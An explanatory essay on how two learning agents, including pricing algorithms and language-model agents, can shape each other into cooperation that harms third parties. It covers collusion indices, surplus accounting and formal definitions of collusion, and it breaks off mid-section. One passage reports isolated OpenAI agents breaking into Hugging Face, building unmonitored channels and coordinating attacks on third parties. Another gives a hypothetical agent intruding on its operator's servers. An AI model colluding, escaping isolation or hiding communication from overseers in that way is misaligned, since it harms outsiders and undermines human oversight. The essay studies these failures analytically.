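# When two agents shape each other into cooperation at the expense of third parties

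## Shaping, surplus and outsiders: the terms needed

In game theory and machine learning, shaping means choosing one's own behaviour to influence how another agent learns to behave. Researchers usually judge it by the results for the two agents involved, so if both end up better off, shaping has helped them cooperate. But the agents' choices often affect people outside the interaction, who can lose while both agents gain. The best-studied example is sellers who learn to keep prices high.

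In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two pricing programs in a simulated market. Each program sold one product, and buyers could switch between the two. In every period the programs set their prices simultaneously, and each then saw what the other had charged. They learned by trial and error. Each kept a running estimate of what every price would earn in a given situation, mostly chose the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tried another at random. They were not told to cooperate and could not exchange messages. Competition would have put prices about 47 per cent above cost, and a single owner of both products would have charged roughly twice that mark-up. The programs settled somewhat below the single owner's price and well above the competitive one. Across the settings tested, they captured 70 to 90 per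 cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made.

Both sellers gained, and the buyers either paid more or went without. The high prices lasted because undercutting was unprofitable. When one program cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices.

Neither program was a shaper in the strict sense, because each treated its rival's last price as one more fact about the market and had no model of the rival as a learner. Each program's reactions did in effect train the other to stop undercutting, but this was unplanned. Buyers pay the same price whether or not the effect is planned.

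Explaining when a pair's gain comes from outsiders, and what kind of evidence can show that it does, requires a few terms from game theory and economics. An outsider is anyone outside the pair whose payoff depends on the pair's choices.

### Shapers and learners

The shaper is the agent that anticipates the other's adaptation, and the learner is the agent that adapts. Suppose two neighbours share a driveway. One clears all of it on the first snowy morning, and after that does so only if the other took the previous turn. The second neighbour, who never used to shovel, learns that taking a turn means having the next snowy morning off, and starts doing it regularly. The drive is now clear every snowy morning, and each neighbour shovels on half of them. The postman, an outsider, also benefits from the clear drive.

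In machine learning, shaping is usually called opponent shaping. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) traces it to work by Jakob Foerster and colleagues in 2018. Most learning algorithms treat the other players as a fixed part of the environment, whereas a shaping algorithm treats them as learners and tries to influence what they learn. Methods for computing this influence vary a good deal.

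In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested shaping with two copies of a small language model. In one of their games, the stag hunt, each player picks stag or hare. Stag scores the most, but only if both pick it, while hare scores less but is safe. Two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 points a round each, because nine runs in ten ended with both hunting hare. The researchers then turned one of the two into a shaper by rewarding it over a period that included several of the other's updates, and both players averaged about 3.96. Here shaping fixed a failure of trust without harming anyone in the game.

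### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player; for a seller it is usually profit. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and the standard demonstration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will do:

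| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 4 |
| You defect | You get 4, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). So both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating. Two sellers face much the same problem if cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the other.

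Cooperation can last in a repeated game, in which the same players meet round after round and can base each choice on what happened before. Suppose a player values each round at a fraction d of the round before it, and the other player cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − d). Defecting now is worth 4 in this round and 1 in every later round, or 4 + d/(1 − d) in total. Cooperation is at least as good whenever d is one third or more, so players who care moderately about the future can hold each other to it. For the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.4 for keeping prices at the single owner's level.

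Shaping offers another way out of the dilemma, but it can also let one agent exploit the other. When Garcia Segura and colleagues ran the repeated prisoner's dilemma with two ordinary learners, both ended at 1 point a round. With one shaper and one learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10, because the learner kept cooperating while the shaper defected. The two agents reached mutual cooperation only after the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it did best when both cooperated. The learner then averaged 2.86.

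### Better off, according to which list

A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. In the table above, moving from 1 each to 3 each is a Pareto improvement for the pair, but moving to 4 and 0 is not. An outcome is on the Pareto frontier when no Pareto improvement on it is possible.

Whether an outcome is Pareto optimal or a Pareto improvement depends on who is counted, and writers often leave this unstated. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) studies pricing algorithms run by unequal firms. When only the firms are counted, the profits the algorithms reached lay on the Pareto frontier and the profits from ordinary competition did not. The same paper describes prices above the competitive level as harmful to consumers, so once buyers are counted too, the move from competition to higher prices is no longer a Pareto improvement.

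The move back to competition is not a Pareto improvement either, because the sellers would lose by it. When everyone is counted, the Pareto criterion cannot rank the two outcomes. To compare them, economists add up gains and losses in money, which treats a pound to a seller as equal to a pound to a buyer. One can object to that assumption, but the method does at least count the buyers.

### Surplus, and where it goes

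Surplus is the gain from a transaction. If a product costs 4 to make and sells for 5, two buyers who value it at 10 and 7 will both buy it. Buyers' surplus, value minus price, is 5 + 2 = 7. Sellers' surplus, price minus cost, is 1 + 1 = 2. Total surplus is the sum, 9.

Now the sellers raise the price to 9. Only the first buyer still buys, with a surplus of 1, and the sellers make 5, so total surplus drops from 9 to 6. The lost 3 is deadweight loss, which is surplus that nobody receives because a worthwhile trade did not happen. Here, the second buyer valued the product at 3 more than it cost to make but did not buy it. The sellers are 3 better off and the buyers 6 worse off.

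That loss of 6 is also an externality, an effect of the sellers' choices on outsiders that does not enter the sellers' own payoffs. Economists call an externality that works through prices a pecuniary externality, to distinguish it from those like smoke or noise. An externality can also be positive, like the postman's clear path.

The same accounting works in simulated markets. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had language models set prices in a four-seller version of the market from Calvano and colleagues. Lee computed two benchmarks in advance, both common in work on pricing algorithms. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, where each seller's price is the best response to the others' prices. The joint-profit benchmark is the outcome that maximises the sellers' combined profit, as a single monopolist would.

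| Four-seller market, unit cost 1.00 | Competitive benchmark | Joint-profit benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Sellers' surplus, all four together | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Buyers' surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Total surplus | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Share of demand that goes unserved | 1.7% | 23.7% |

Between the first column and the second, the sellers gain about 0.48 and the buyers lose about 0.66. The difference of 0.18, a bit more than a quarter of the buyers' loss, is deadweight loss from buyers who drop out. Sellers make a profit even in the competitive benchmark, because the products differ a little and some buyers prefer one to another. Each seller can therefore charge a third more than cost without any cooperation.

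### The collusion index

Profits in one simulated market are hard to compare with profits in another, so researchers put them on a common scale:

collusion index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means that the sellers earn what they would at the competitive benchmark, and 1 means that they earn as much as a monopolist would. In Lee's market, a seller earns 0.0815 at the competitive benchmark and 0.2011 at the monopoly benchmark. When all four sellers ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, they earned about 0.1765 each on average, which gives an index of (0.1765 − 0.0815) / (0.2011 − 0.0815), or 0.79. Calvano and colleagues found values of 70 to 90 per cent on the same measure.

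The index covers only the sellers' side of the market, so it can be badly misleading. When Lee ran the market with four sellers on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that the sellers lost sales and profit. The index came out at about −0.15, which on its own looks like fiercer competition than the competitive benchmark. But buyers' surplus was 0.29, less than the 0.36 that a perfect cartel would have left them. Lee also reports indices for buyers' surplus and total surplus, without which this market would have looked harmless.

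An average can also hide differences between the sellers. Some papers, such as *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), calculate the ratio for each seller separately. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) gives the example of two sellers scoring 0.1 and 0.1, 0 and 0.2, or −0.1 and 0.3, whose average is the same in all three cases. In the last case, one seller does worse than under competition, so the outcome isn't a Pareto improvement even for the pair. The effects on buyers may also differ across the three cases.

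Nor does a high index reveal how the sellers got there, and economists disagree about whether high prices alone deserve the name of collusion.

### Collusion, conflict and miscoordination

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three kinds of failure among interacting AI systems. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. In the report's simulations, two driving models, one taught American rules and the other Indian rules, failed to make way for an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 runs because they pulled over to different sides. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap, such as people overfishing a shared lake. The report counts any outcome in such a setting that is off the agents' Pareto frontier as conflict. Collusion is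 cooperation that other people do not want, typically secret and "at the expense of one or more other parties".

Petrol retailing in Germany is their main real-world example of collusion. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the underlying study, report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that margins rose by almost 40 per cent in markets of two or three stations where every station had adopted pricing software, compared with similar markets where none had.

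The first two categories depend on the agents' own goals and payoffs. The third requires a prior judgement about whether the agents should cooperate at all, which their payoffs don't determine. Two sellers in a price war are off their own Pareto frontier, just like two fleets overfishing a lake. Unless we have already decided that sellers should compete, the price war counts as conflict, and ending it looks like a success. Hammond and colleagues list opponent shaping among the possible remedies for conflict.

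The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its online curriculum, describes opponent shaping as a dual-use capability, meaning it can serve good or bad ends, and acknowledges that there is no clear technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. If so, a method that reliably brings two agents out of mutual defection will work both for fishing fleets limiting their catch and for petrol stations fixing prices. A researcher who records only the two agents' scores will see the same success in both cases.

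## Why a two-player payoff table cannot show harm to outsiders

Each cell of a two-player payoff table holds two numbers, one per player. The table omits the players' effects on anyone else, and even a very small market can show how large those effects can be.

### Two sellers who limit their output

Two sellers of the same product each choose to make 3 units or 4. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they make. If both make 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18. If both make 4, the price falls to 4 and each earns 16. If one makes 3 and the other 4, the price is 5, and the one making 3 earns 15 while the other earns 20.

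| | The other makes 3 | The other makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| You make 3 | You get 18, the other gets 18 | You get 15, the other gets 20 |
| You make 4 | You get 20, the other gets 15 | You get 16, the other gets 16 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which making 3 counts as cooperating. Each seller earns more by making 4 whatever the other does (20 instead of 18, or 16 instead of 15), so in a single round both make 4. Even if the sellers could make any amount they liked, 4 each would still be the Nash equilibrium, while 3 each is half of a monopolist's output. In the repeated game, sellers who value the next round at least half as much as the present one can hold each other to 3 by threatening to make 4 in every later round if either makes more than 3.

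Now add the buyers. With this price formula, buyers' surplus is half the square of the number of units sold.

| Units made | Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 35 | 24.5 | 59.5 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |

The sellers' best joint outcome is the worst one for the buyers and for everyone taken together. When the sellers move from 4 units each to 3, they gain 4 in total and the buyers lose 14. The buyers pay 12 of that to the sellers, as an extra 2 on each of the six units they still buy. They lose the other 2 as surplus on the two units that the sellers no longer make. The sellers gain only 4 because they also give up the 8 they used to earn on those two units. The buyers' loss exceeds the sellers' gain by 10, which is the deadweight loss.

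Suppose one seller, the shaper, trains the other to make 3 units while it keeps making 4. The shaper earns 20 and the learner earns 15. If we consider only the two sellers, this is exploitation, and an obvious fix is to change the shaper's payoffs until it cooperates in return, as Garcia Segura and colleagues did in their prisoner's dilemma. In this market, that fix would reduce the buyers' surplus from 24.5 to 18.

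### A supplier and a retailer

With the same buyers, the two firms could instead be a supplier and a retailer. The supplier makes the product at no cost and sells it to the retailer, who sells it to the public. If the retailer pays a wholesale price w, its best shop price is halfway between w and 12, and it sells (12 − w)/2 units. The supplier therefore earns w(12 − w)/2, which is largest when w is 6. The shop price is then 9, and the retailer sells 3 units. The supplier earns 18, the retailer 9, and the buyers' surplus is 4.5.

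If the two firms choose the shop price together, their most profitable price is 6. They sell 6 units and earn 36 between them instead of 27, while buyers' surplus rises from 4.5 to 18. The supplier could, for example, sell the retailer the goods at cost and charge a fixed fee. Any fee between 18 and 27 leaves both firms better off. Economists call the original problem double marginalisation, meaning that each firm adds its own margin and ignores the sales the other loses as a result.

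The coordinated firms reach the same outcome as the two cooperating sellers, with a price of 6, six units sold, 36 for the pair and 18 for the buyers. The buyers lost in the first market because they started from 32, and gained in the second because they started from 4.5.

Such a difference need not appear in the pair's payoffs. Suppose the supplier and the retailer choose their margins at the same time, each picking 3 or 4, and the shop price is the sum. If both choose 3, the price is 6, six units sell, and each firm earns 18. If both choose 4, the price is 8, four units sell, and each earns 16. If they choose differently, the price is 7, five units sell, and the firm that chose 3 earns 15 while the other earns 20. These payoffs are identical to those of the two competing sellers. But buyers' surplus is now 18 when both firms cooperate, 12.5 when one does and 8 when neither does.

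Cooperation gives the pair an extra 4 in both markets, but it takes 14 from the buyers in one and gives them 10 in the other. Nobody could tell from the two firms' scores alone which market produced them. Laboratory studies with people have similarly used dilemmas that differ only in their effects on third parties.

### Adding up the gains and losses

Let G be the change in the pair's combined payoff and H the change in the outsiders' combined payoff, both in money. The change in total surplus is G + H. Cooperation created surplus if this sum is positive, only moved surplus around if the sum is zero, and destroyed some if the sum is negative.

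| What the pair does | G | H | G + H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers cut output from 4 units each to 3 | +4 | −14 | −10 |
| Two sellers raise the price from 4 to 6, and all eight buyers still buy | +16 | −16 | 0 |
| Two sellers join their factories, which cuts the cost of a unit from 3 to 2 | +7 | −5.5 | +1.5 |
| A supplier and a retailer set the shop price together | +9 | +13.5 | +22.5 |

In the second row, every buyer wants one unit and will pay the higher price for it, so demand is fixed and no trade is lost. The sellers gain exactly what the buyers lose. The cartel therefore leaves total surplus unchanged, and someone who looks only at the total will not see the harm to buyers.

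In the third row, the sellers face the same demand as before but start with a cost of 3 per unit. When they compete, they make 3 units each, sell at 6 and earn 9 each, and the buyers' surplus is 18. As one firm with a cost of 2, they make 5 units, sell at 7 and earn 25, and the buyers' surplus is 12.5. The buyers are worse off, although the total of profits and buyers' surplus has gone up. Economists call a change that raises the total a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, because the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they are not obliged to.

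The sign of H and the sign of G + H are therefore separate questions, and a study that reports only G answers neither.

*What counts as defection?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses the same kind of sum to define defection. Every player gets a weight of zero or more, and an action is a defection if it raises the actor's own payoff while lowering the weighted total. If one seller goes from 3 units to 4 while the other stays at 3, the first gains 2 and the second loses 3. When the two sellers carry equal weight and the buyers carry none, the total falls, so this is a defection. The buyers gain 6.5, so when everyone carries equal weight, the total rises by 5.5 and it isn't one. The weights could come from a social agreement or from bargaining, and the definition doesn't specify which.

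### What the standard classifications of games use

Game theorists can list every two-player game with two actions each, usually by replacing each player's four payoffs with their ranks, so that the sellers' 20, 18, 16 and 15 become 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which makes 576 games. According to *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024), that falls to 144 if games that differ only in how the actions are labelled count as one, and to 78 if games that differ only by swapping the players do too. Allowing ties raises the 78 to 726. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) credits Goforth and Robinson with arranging the games without ties into a "periodic table" in 2005.

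Other schemes use less information or combine it differently. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) looks only at how a player's two actions compare when the other player's action is held constant. This gives three classes, and the prisoner's dilemma falls into the one that players can solve by ruling out inferior actions. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) describes a taxonomy by Bruns, which sorts the 144 games into seven families by the players' payoffs at equilibrium. Bruns calls a game "win-win" when both players get their highest payoff in the same cell.

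These lists also serve as test material for AI systems. *TMGBench* (2024) uses the 144 classes to evaluate the strategic reasoning of language models.

All of these schemes use only the two players' payoffs. The two sellers have the same payoffs as the supplier and its retailer, so every scheme puts both pairs in the same class, as would any finer scheme that used exact payoffs instead of ranks. Yet H is −14 in one market and +10 in the other. The outsiders' payoffs are four further numbers, one for each cell, and the players' eight payoffs do not limit them. Even "win-win" describes only the two players, so two factories that both save most by emptying their waste into the same river are playing a win-win game, whatever the harm to people downstream.

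Adding the outsiders' payoffs to each cell would fix this. If the outsiders' payoffs are also ranked, each of the 576 games splits into 24, and the ranks show whether outsiders gain or lose in a move from one cell to another. The ranks still do not determine the sign of G + H, which depends on the amounts.

### Alliances inside a zero-sum game

The outsiders so far have been passive, but they can also be players in the same game. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the two have no reason to cooperate. With three players, two can gain together at the expense of the third. Every outcome is still Pareto optimal when all three players are counted, but some changes may be Pareto improvements for two of them.

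*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) defines this situation as an alliance dilemma. A game contains one if the payoffs for two players form a social dilemma when the third player's behaviour is held constant. In a social dilemma here, each player prefers mutual cooperation both to mutual defection and to being exploited, but greed, fear or both tempt them to defect. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it, and fear means that mutual defection gives a higher payoff than being exploited.

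In a game called Matching, three players each pick one of two actions and share a prize of 1. If all three match, each gets a third. If one player's action differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the other two get a half each. Suppose the third player always picks the first action. The other two would do best to pick the second action together, for a half each instead of a third, but a player who switches alone gets nothing. The pair therefore face a fear-type dilemma, much like the stag hunt. An analyst who saw only the pair's payoffs would want to help them trust each other, but their combined gain of one third would come entirely from the third player.

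The researchers generated 1,000 random symmetric three-player games, tested eleven fixed strategies for the third player in each, and found an alliance dilemma in 54 per cent of the games. This frequency applies only to one family of games with two actions per player, but it makes it unlikely that Matching is a rare exception.

They also had learning agents play a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and, on each turn, must give one to another player or throw it away. Whoever holds the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players who tie share it. Giving a chip away only helps a competitor, so the equilibrium is for everyone to discard, and each player gets a third. Two players who swap chips would get a half each and leave the third with nothing. Three independent learners settled on discarding and never learned to swap.

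Then the researchers replaced one learner with a bot that copied what the remaining learner did to it, returning a gift for a gift. The remaining learner learned to give, and the two shared the prize. The bot was programmed to reciprocate and did not plan, but it had the effect on the learner that a shaper would aim for. For the pair, G was one third and H was minus one third.

Hughes and colleagues treat the learners' inability to form alliances as a shortcoming and propose fixing it by letting agents sign binding contracts. Two agents with contracts consistently beat a third without them. When all three could sign, they competed for partners. The paper compares the resulting exchange of chips to a rise in economic output, while cautioning that the model is a toy. But the prize stays 1 no matter how many chips change hands, so the exchange adds nothing to the players' total payoff.

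### Formal definitions of collusion

A definition of collusion has to include the third party. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues give a general definition for learning agents with incomplete information in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) restate it in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* to analyse their own experiment, in which they offered language models secret tools.

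The definition compares two ways of playing a game, a baseline and an alternative. The alternative is weakly collusive if at least two players, the colluders, each expect to earn more than under the baseline, and at least one other player, a victim, expects to earn less. Strong collusion also requires both ways of playing to be Nash equilibria. The agents' intentions don't matter. Zeng and Rudzicz test only for the weak version, because language models need not play Nash equilibria.

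If we count the buyers as an agent and take 4 units each as the baseline, our two sellers collude weakly when they make 3 units each. In a single round they do not collude strongly, because either could earn more by making 4. In the repeated game they can collude strongly, provided they care enough about later rounds for the threat of a return to 4 to deter them from raising output.

Under this definition, a victim can be anyone who loses, even if others gain. Suppose that when the supplier and retailer coordinate, buyers gain 13.5 and a rival shop loses 2 in profit. The two firms are then weakly colluding against the rival, although H is +11.5.

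Critics have pointed out that the roles of colluder and victim are not fixed. Suppose an AI agent tries to break into its operator's servers, a second agent assigned to monitor it reports the attempt, and the operator shuts the first agent down. Compared with a baseline in which the monitor stays silent, the operator gains, the monitor gains if it earns a reward for catching intruders, and the intruder loses. By the definition, the operator and the monitor have weakly colluded against the intruder. Nobody would call this collusion, because nobody thinks the intruder had a right to the outcome it lost. The definition doesn't include such rights, so whoever applies it has to decide who has them when choosing the victims and the baseline.

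Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) fix both the baseline and the measure of outsiders' welfare in advance in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, a paper whose main aim is to stop algorithms from learning to retaliate. The baseline is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, repeated forever. The analyst supplies a welfare function that assigns one number to the outsiders in each round. Play is collusive if it meets two conditions. First, it must rest on a threat, meaning that a deviation by either player would trigger a punishment and neither could gain by deviating at any point, even during a punishment. Second, the third party's total welfare, with later rounds discounted, must be lower than under the baseline.

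The definition classifies both markets correctly. The sellers who hold each other to 3 units leave the buyers 18 a round instead of 32, so they are colluding. A supplier and a retailer who hold each other to margins of 3, by the same threats and for the same payoffs, leave the buyers 18 instead of 8, so they aren't. Only the third-party function differs between the two cases, so without it the definition would classify them the same way.

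Requiring a threat excludes some harm. If two pricing programs both made 3 units because neither had explored enough to find that 4 pays better, the buyers would lose the same 14 a round, but no threat of punishment would be keeping the price high. The definition by Foxabbott and colleagues also excludes some harm, because it requires the colluders to gain. It leaves out Lee's GPT-5 nano sellers, who on average earned less by overcharging.

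### Harm compared with what?

Every figure for H depends on a baseline. Two sellers making 3 units each leave the buyers a surplus of 18. The buyers are 18 better off than with no market, but 14 worse off than under one-shot competition. They are 54 worse off than if the product sold at its cost of zero, because they would then buy 12 units and have a surplus of 72. Compared with a monopoly, they lose nothing, because a monopolist would charge the same price.

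One-shot competition is the usual baseline for sellers, and a reasonable one, because it describes what they would do without any hold over each other. In other games, a one-shot baseline may not exist or may not be unique. Of the 144 classes of two-by-two game, *TMGBench* counts 108 with a single equilibrium, 18 with two and 18 with none, if players cannot randomise. When there are two, the same behaviour can leave outsiders worse off than in one and better off than in the other. Sivachandran and Paleja note that finding a Nash equilibrium in large games is computationally intractable in general.

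Zeng and Rudzicz avoid the calculation by observing how the same models play without the secret tools and using that as their baseline. This isolates the effect of the tools, but it would miss any collusion that already happens without them. Similarly, if the baseline were the behaviour of Calvano and colleagues' trained programs, the programs' high prices would look normal.

*Colosseum* (2026), a method for auditing groups of language-model agents that work together on one task, measures collusion by how far the group falls short of the best possible result on that task. This suits agents with a common employer, but not a market, where nobody has given the sellers a joint task. If the task were to maximise total surplus, even ordinary competition between our sellers, which reaches 64 out of a possible 72, would count as a shortfall.

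Harm to an outsider is not enough to make cooperation collusive, because competition also harms rivals. The seller who goes from 3 units to 4 costs the other seller 3, and two firms that develop a better product together may ruin a third. A definition that requires only a victim would therefore count most successful partnerships as collusive. This objection has less force against H, because H includes the buyers. When a rival loses customers to a better product, the buyers gain something, and their gain can outweigh the rival's loss. When sellers restrict output, there is usually no such gain to offset the harm.

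That reply doesn't cover the Gifting game, which has no buyers and in which the alliance merely transfers a prize from one player to two. Whether the third player has grounds for complaint depends on the rules everyone accepted at the start, and many board games allow alliances.

### Harm, secrecy or disapproval

People who work on AI safety disagree about what "collusion" should mean. Some define it by harm to a third party, as the formal definitions do. Others define it as a secret agreement, as dictionaries do, or simply as cooperation that people disapprove of.

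Secrecy is not sufficient for collusion, and it does not seem necessary. It can be looked for, and its absence explains why agents working together on a large coding task are not colluding, since they have no reason to hide what they are doing. But two donors who secretly agree to pay a stranger's debts are not colluding either. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) distinguishes explicit collusion, through meetings, written agreements or messages, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other's moves without communicating. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs had no channel for making an agreement, so they had no agreement to keep secret.

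In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents built unmonitored channels between themselves and used them to coordinate attacks on third parties. Many people called this collusion, but METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the incident, found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to avoid detection by humans. The agents plainly colluded if the standard is harm to outsiders, but it is doubtful that they did under the secrecy definition.

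The disapproval view fits ordinary usage best. Hammond and colleagues come close to this when they describe collusion as cooperation that other people do not want. The view excludes two friends who improve a business plan at their competitors' expense, which most societies regard as fair, and includes joint crimes that have no victim, which people call collusion. But it offers nothing to measure. Two researchers with different views of what agents ought to do will classify the same behaviour differently, and no experiment on the agents can show which is right.

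The disagreement also affects AI companies. Suppose the leading developers agreed to train new models more slowly. They would be restricting output together, like our two sellers, and customers would wait longer for better products. If slower development also made a catastrophe less likely, people who never buy from these companies would benefit. H would be the sum of those two effects, and its sign would depend on how large one thinks the risk is. Antitrust law developed around cases in which cooperation between large firms nearly always hurt the public, so it makes little allowance for that estimate.

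## Mathematical results: pairs that gain at an outsider's expense

In 1987 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton proved that a seller and its customer can profit from a contract at the expense of a cheaper rival that the seller fears will enter its market. The two commit themselves in advance, which limits what the rival can charge. The parties in this model do not learn, but more recent proofs about learning algorithms have a similar structure, except that the commitment is an algorithm and the loser is a buyer or an auctioneer.

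### A contract that keeps out a cheaper rival

The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* present Aghion and Bolton's argument with simple numbers. One buyer wants one unit and values it at 1. The incumbent, the seller already in the market, can make the unit for 1/2. A possible entrant's cost is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and the buyer and the incumbent do not know it when they sign their contract.

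Without a contract, the entrant comes in if its cost is below 1/2, which happens half the time. It charges 1/2, because the incumbent cannot profitably go lower, and the buyer gains 1/2. If the entrant stays out, the incumbent charges 1 and the buyer gains nothing. The buyer's surplus and the incumbent's profit each average 1/4.

The incumbent offers a contract under which the buyer pays 3/4 for the unit, or a penalty of 1/2 if it buys elsewhere. A buyer who signs gets a surplus of 1/4 whatever happens, which equals its average surplus without a contract, so it has no reason to refuse. A buyer who then buys from the entrant has to pay the penalty on top of the entrant's price, so the entrant can charge at most 1/4. Only an entrant with a cost below 1/4 can profit at that price.

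| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entry | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Incumbent's expected profit | 0.250 | 0.313 |
| Buyer's expected surplus | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Entrant's expected profit | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Total | 0.625 | 0.594 |

The incumbent gains about 0.06 and the entrant loses about 0.09. The difference of about 0.03 is deadweight loss, which arises because the entrant stays out when its cost is between 1/4 and 1/2, even though it could make the unit more cheaply than the incumbent.

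The penalty of 1/2 gives the pair the largest expected saving. If the contract limits the entrant's price to p, the entrant comes in with probability p. When it does, the incumbent and the buyer together save 1/2 − p, because the incumbent avoids its production cost of 1/2 and the buyer pays the entrant p. Their expected saving is p(1/2 − p), which is largest when p is 1/4, the price this penalty produces. Without a contract, p is 1/2 and the pair save nothing, because the buyer's gain from entry equals the incumbent's loss.

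Bolton's 1986 thesis, *The Role of Contracts in Industrial Organisation Theory*, had reached the same conclusion for a slightly different market, in a chapter he worked on with Aghion. There too, the contract halves the chance of entry, the incumbent gains and the buyer breaks even. The chapter answers the legal scholars Richard Posner and Robert Bork, who argued that customers would not help a seller keep out cheaper competitors unless the seller compensated them. Bork concluded that such contracts cannot be meant to deter entry. Bolton agrees that customers need compensation, but the incumbent and the buyer can fund it from what they take from the entrant.

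In the earlier examples, the buyers were outsiders. Here the buyer is one of the pair and the outsider is a firm, so checking only whether the customer is worse off would reveal no harm. With many customers, the same check can reveal harm, because each customer is an outsider to the others' contracts. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991), in *Naked Exclusion*, give the example of 100 customers and an entrant that needs at least 15 of them to be viable, so the incumbent only has to sign up 86. If each customer expects the others to sign, each expects no entrant and sees no loss in signing, so they all sign. Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017), in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, study a market in which no single buyer can affect whether entry happens. They find that incumbents profit from using break-up fees to keep out a more efficient entrant, and that banning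 the fees benefits consumers.

Aghion and Bolton's result also depends on the contract staying as written. Under the contract, an entrant with a cost of 0.4 would stay out, and the incumbent would sell to the buyer for a profit of 0.25. But if the incumbent cut the penalty to 0.3, the entrant could sell at 0.45 and make 0.05. The buyer would still pay 0.75 in all, and the incumbent would collect 0.3 instead of 0.25. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that the result fails if such renegotiation is allowed. They also found that it returns, even with renegotiation, if there are investments that pay off only within the buyer-seller relationship.

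### Regret and swap regret

A firm that installs a pricing algorithm commits itself, at least for a while, to responding to rivals in a particular way. Proving anything about such a firm requires specifying what kind of algorithm it uses, and much of the theory assumes a no-regret learner.

An algorithm's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned, had the algorithm taken it in every round, and what the algorithm actually earned. The calculation holds the other players' choices fixed. If the algorithm plays x₁, x₂ and so on while the others play y₁, y₂ and so on, its regret after T rounds is

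regret = max over x of Σ u(x, yₜ) − Σ u(xₜ, yₜ)

where u is its payoff in one round. It is a no-regret algorithm if the regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the others do. Such algorithms exist and are not exotic. A common one, multiplicative weights, shifts probability towards the actions that have done well so far.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. For each action the algorithm used, we calculate how much more it could have earned by playing a single other action in all the rounds where it chose the original action. Swap regret is the sum of these improvements.

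Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one customer per round, and each can charge 1, 2 or 3. The cheaper seller gets the customer. If they charge the same, each gets the customer half the time. Both sellers charge 1 in the first round, 2 in the second and 3 in the third, then repeat. Each seller earns 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 3 per cycle. If a seller had always charged 2, it would have lost the first round, tied in the second and won the third, which also gives 3. Always charging 1 gives 2.5, and always charging 3 gives 1.5. No fixed price would have earned more, so the seller has no regret. But if it had charged 2 whenever it charged 3, it would have earned 3.5 per cycle, so its swap regret is 0.5 per cycle.

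Neither measure accounts for how the rival might have reacted to a different choice. A seller with no regret has done well against the prices its rival actually charged, but those prices may result from shaping.

### A seller that never reacts

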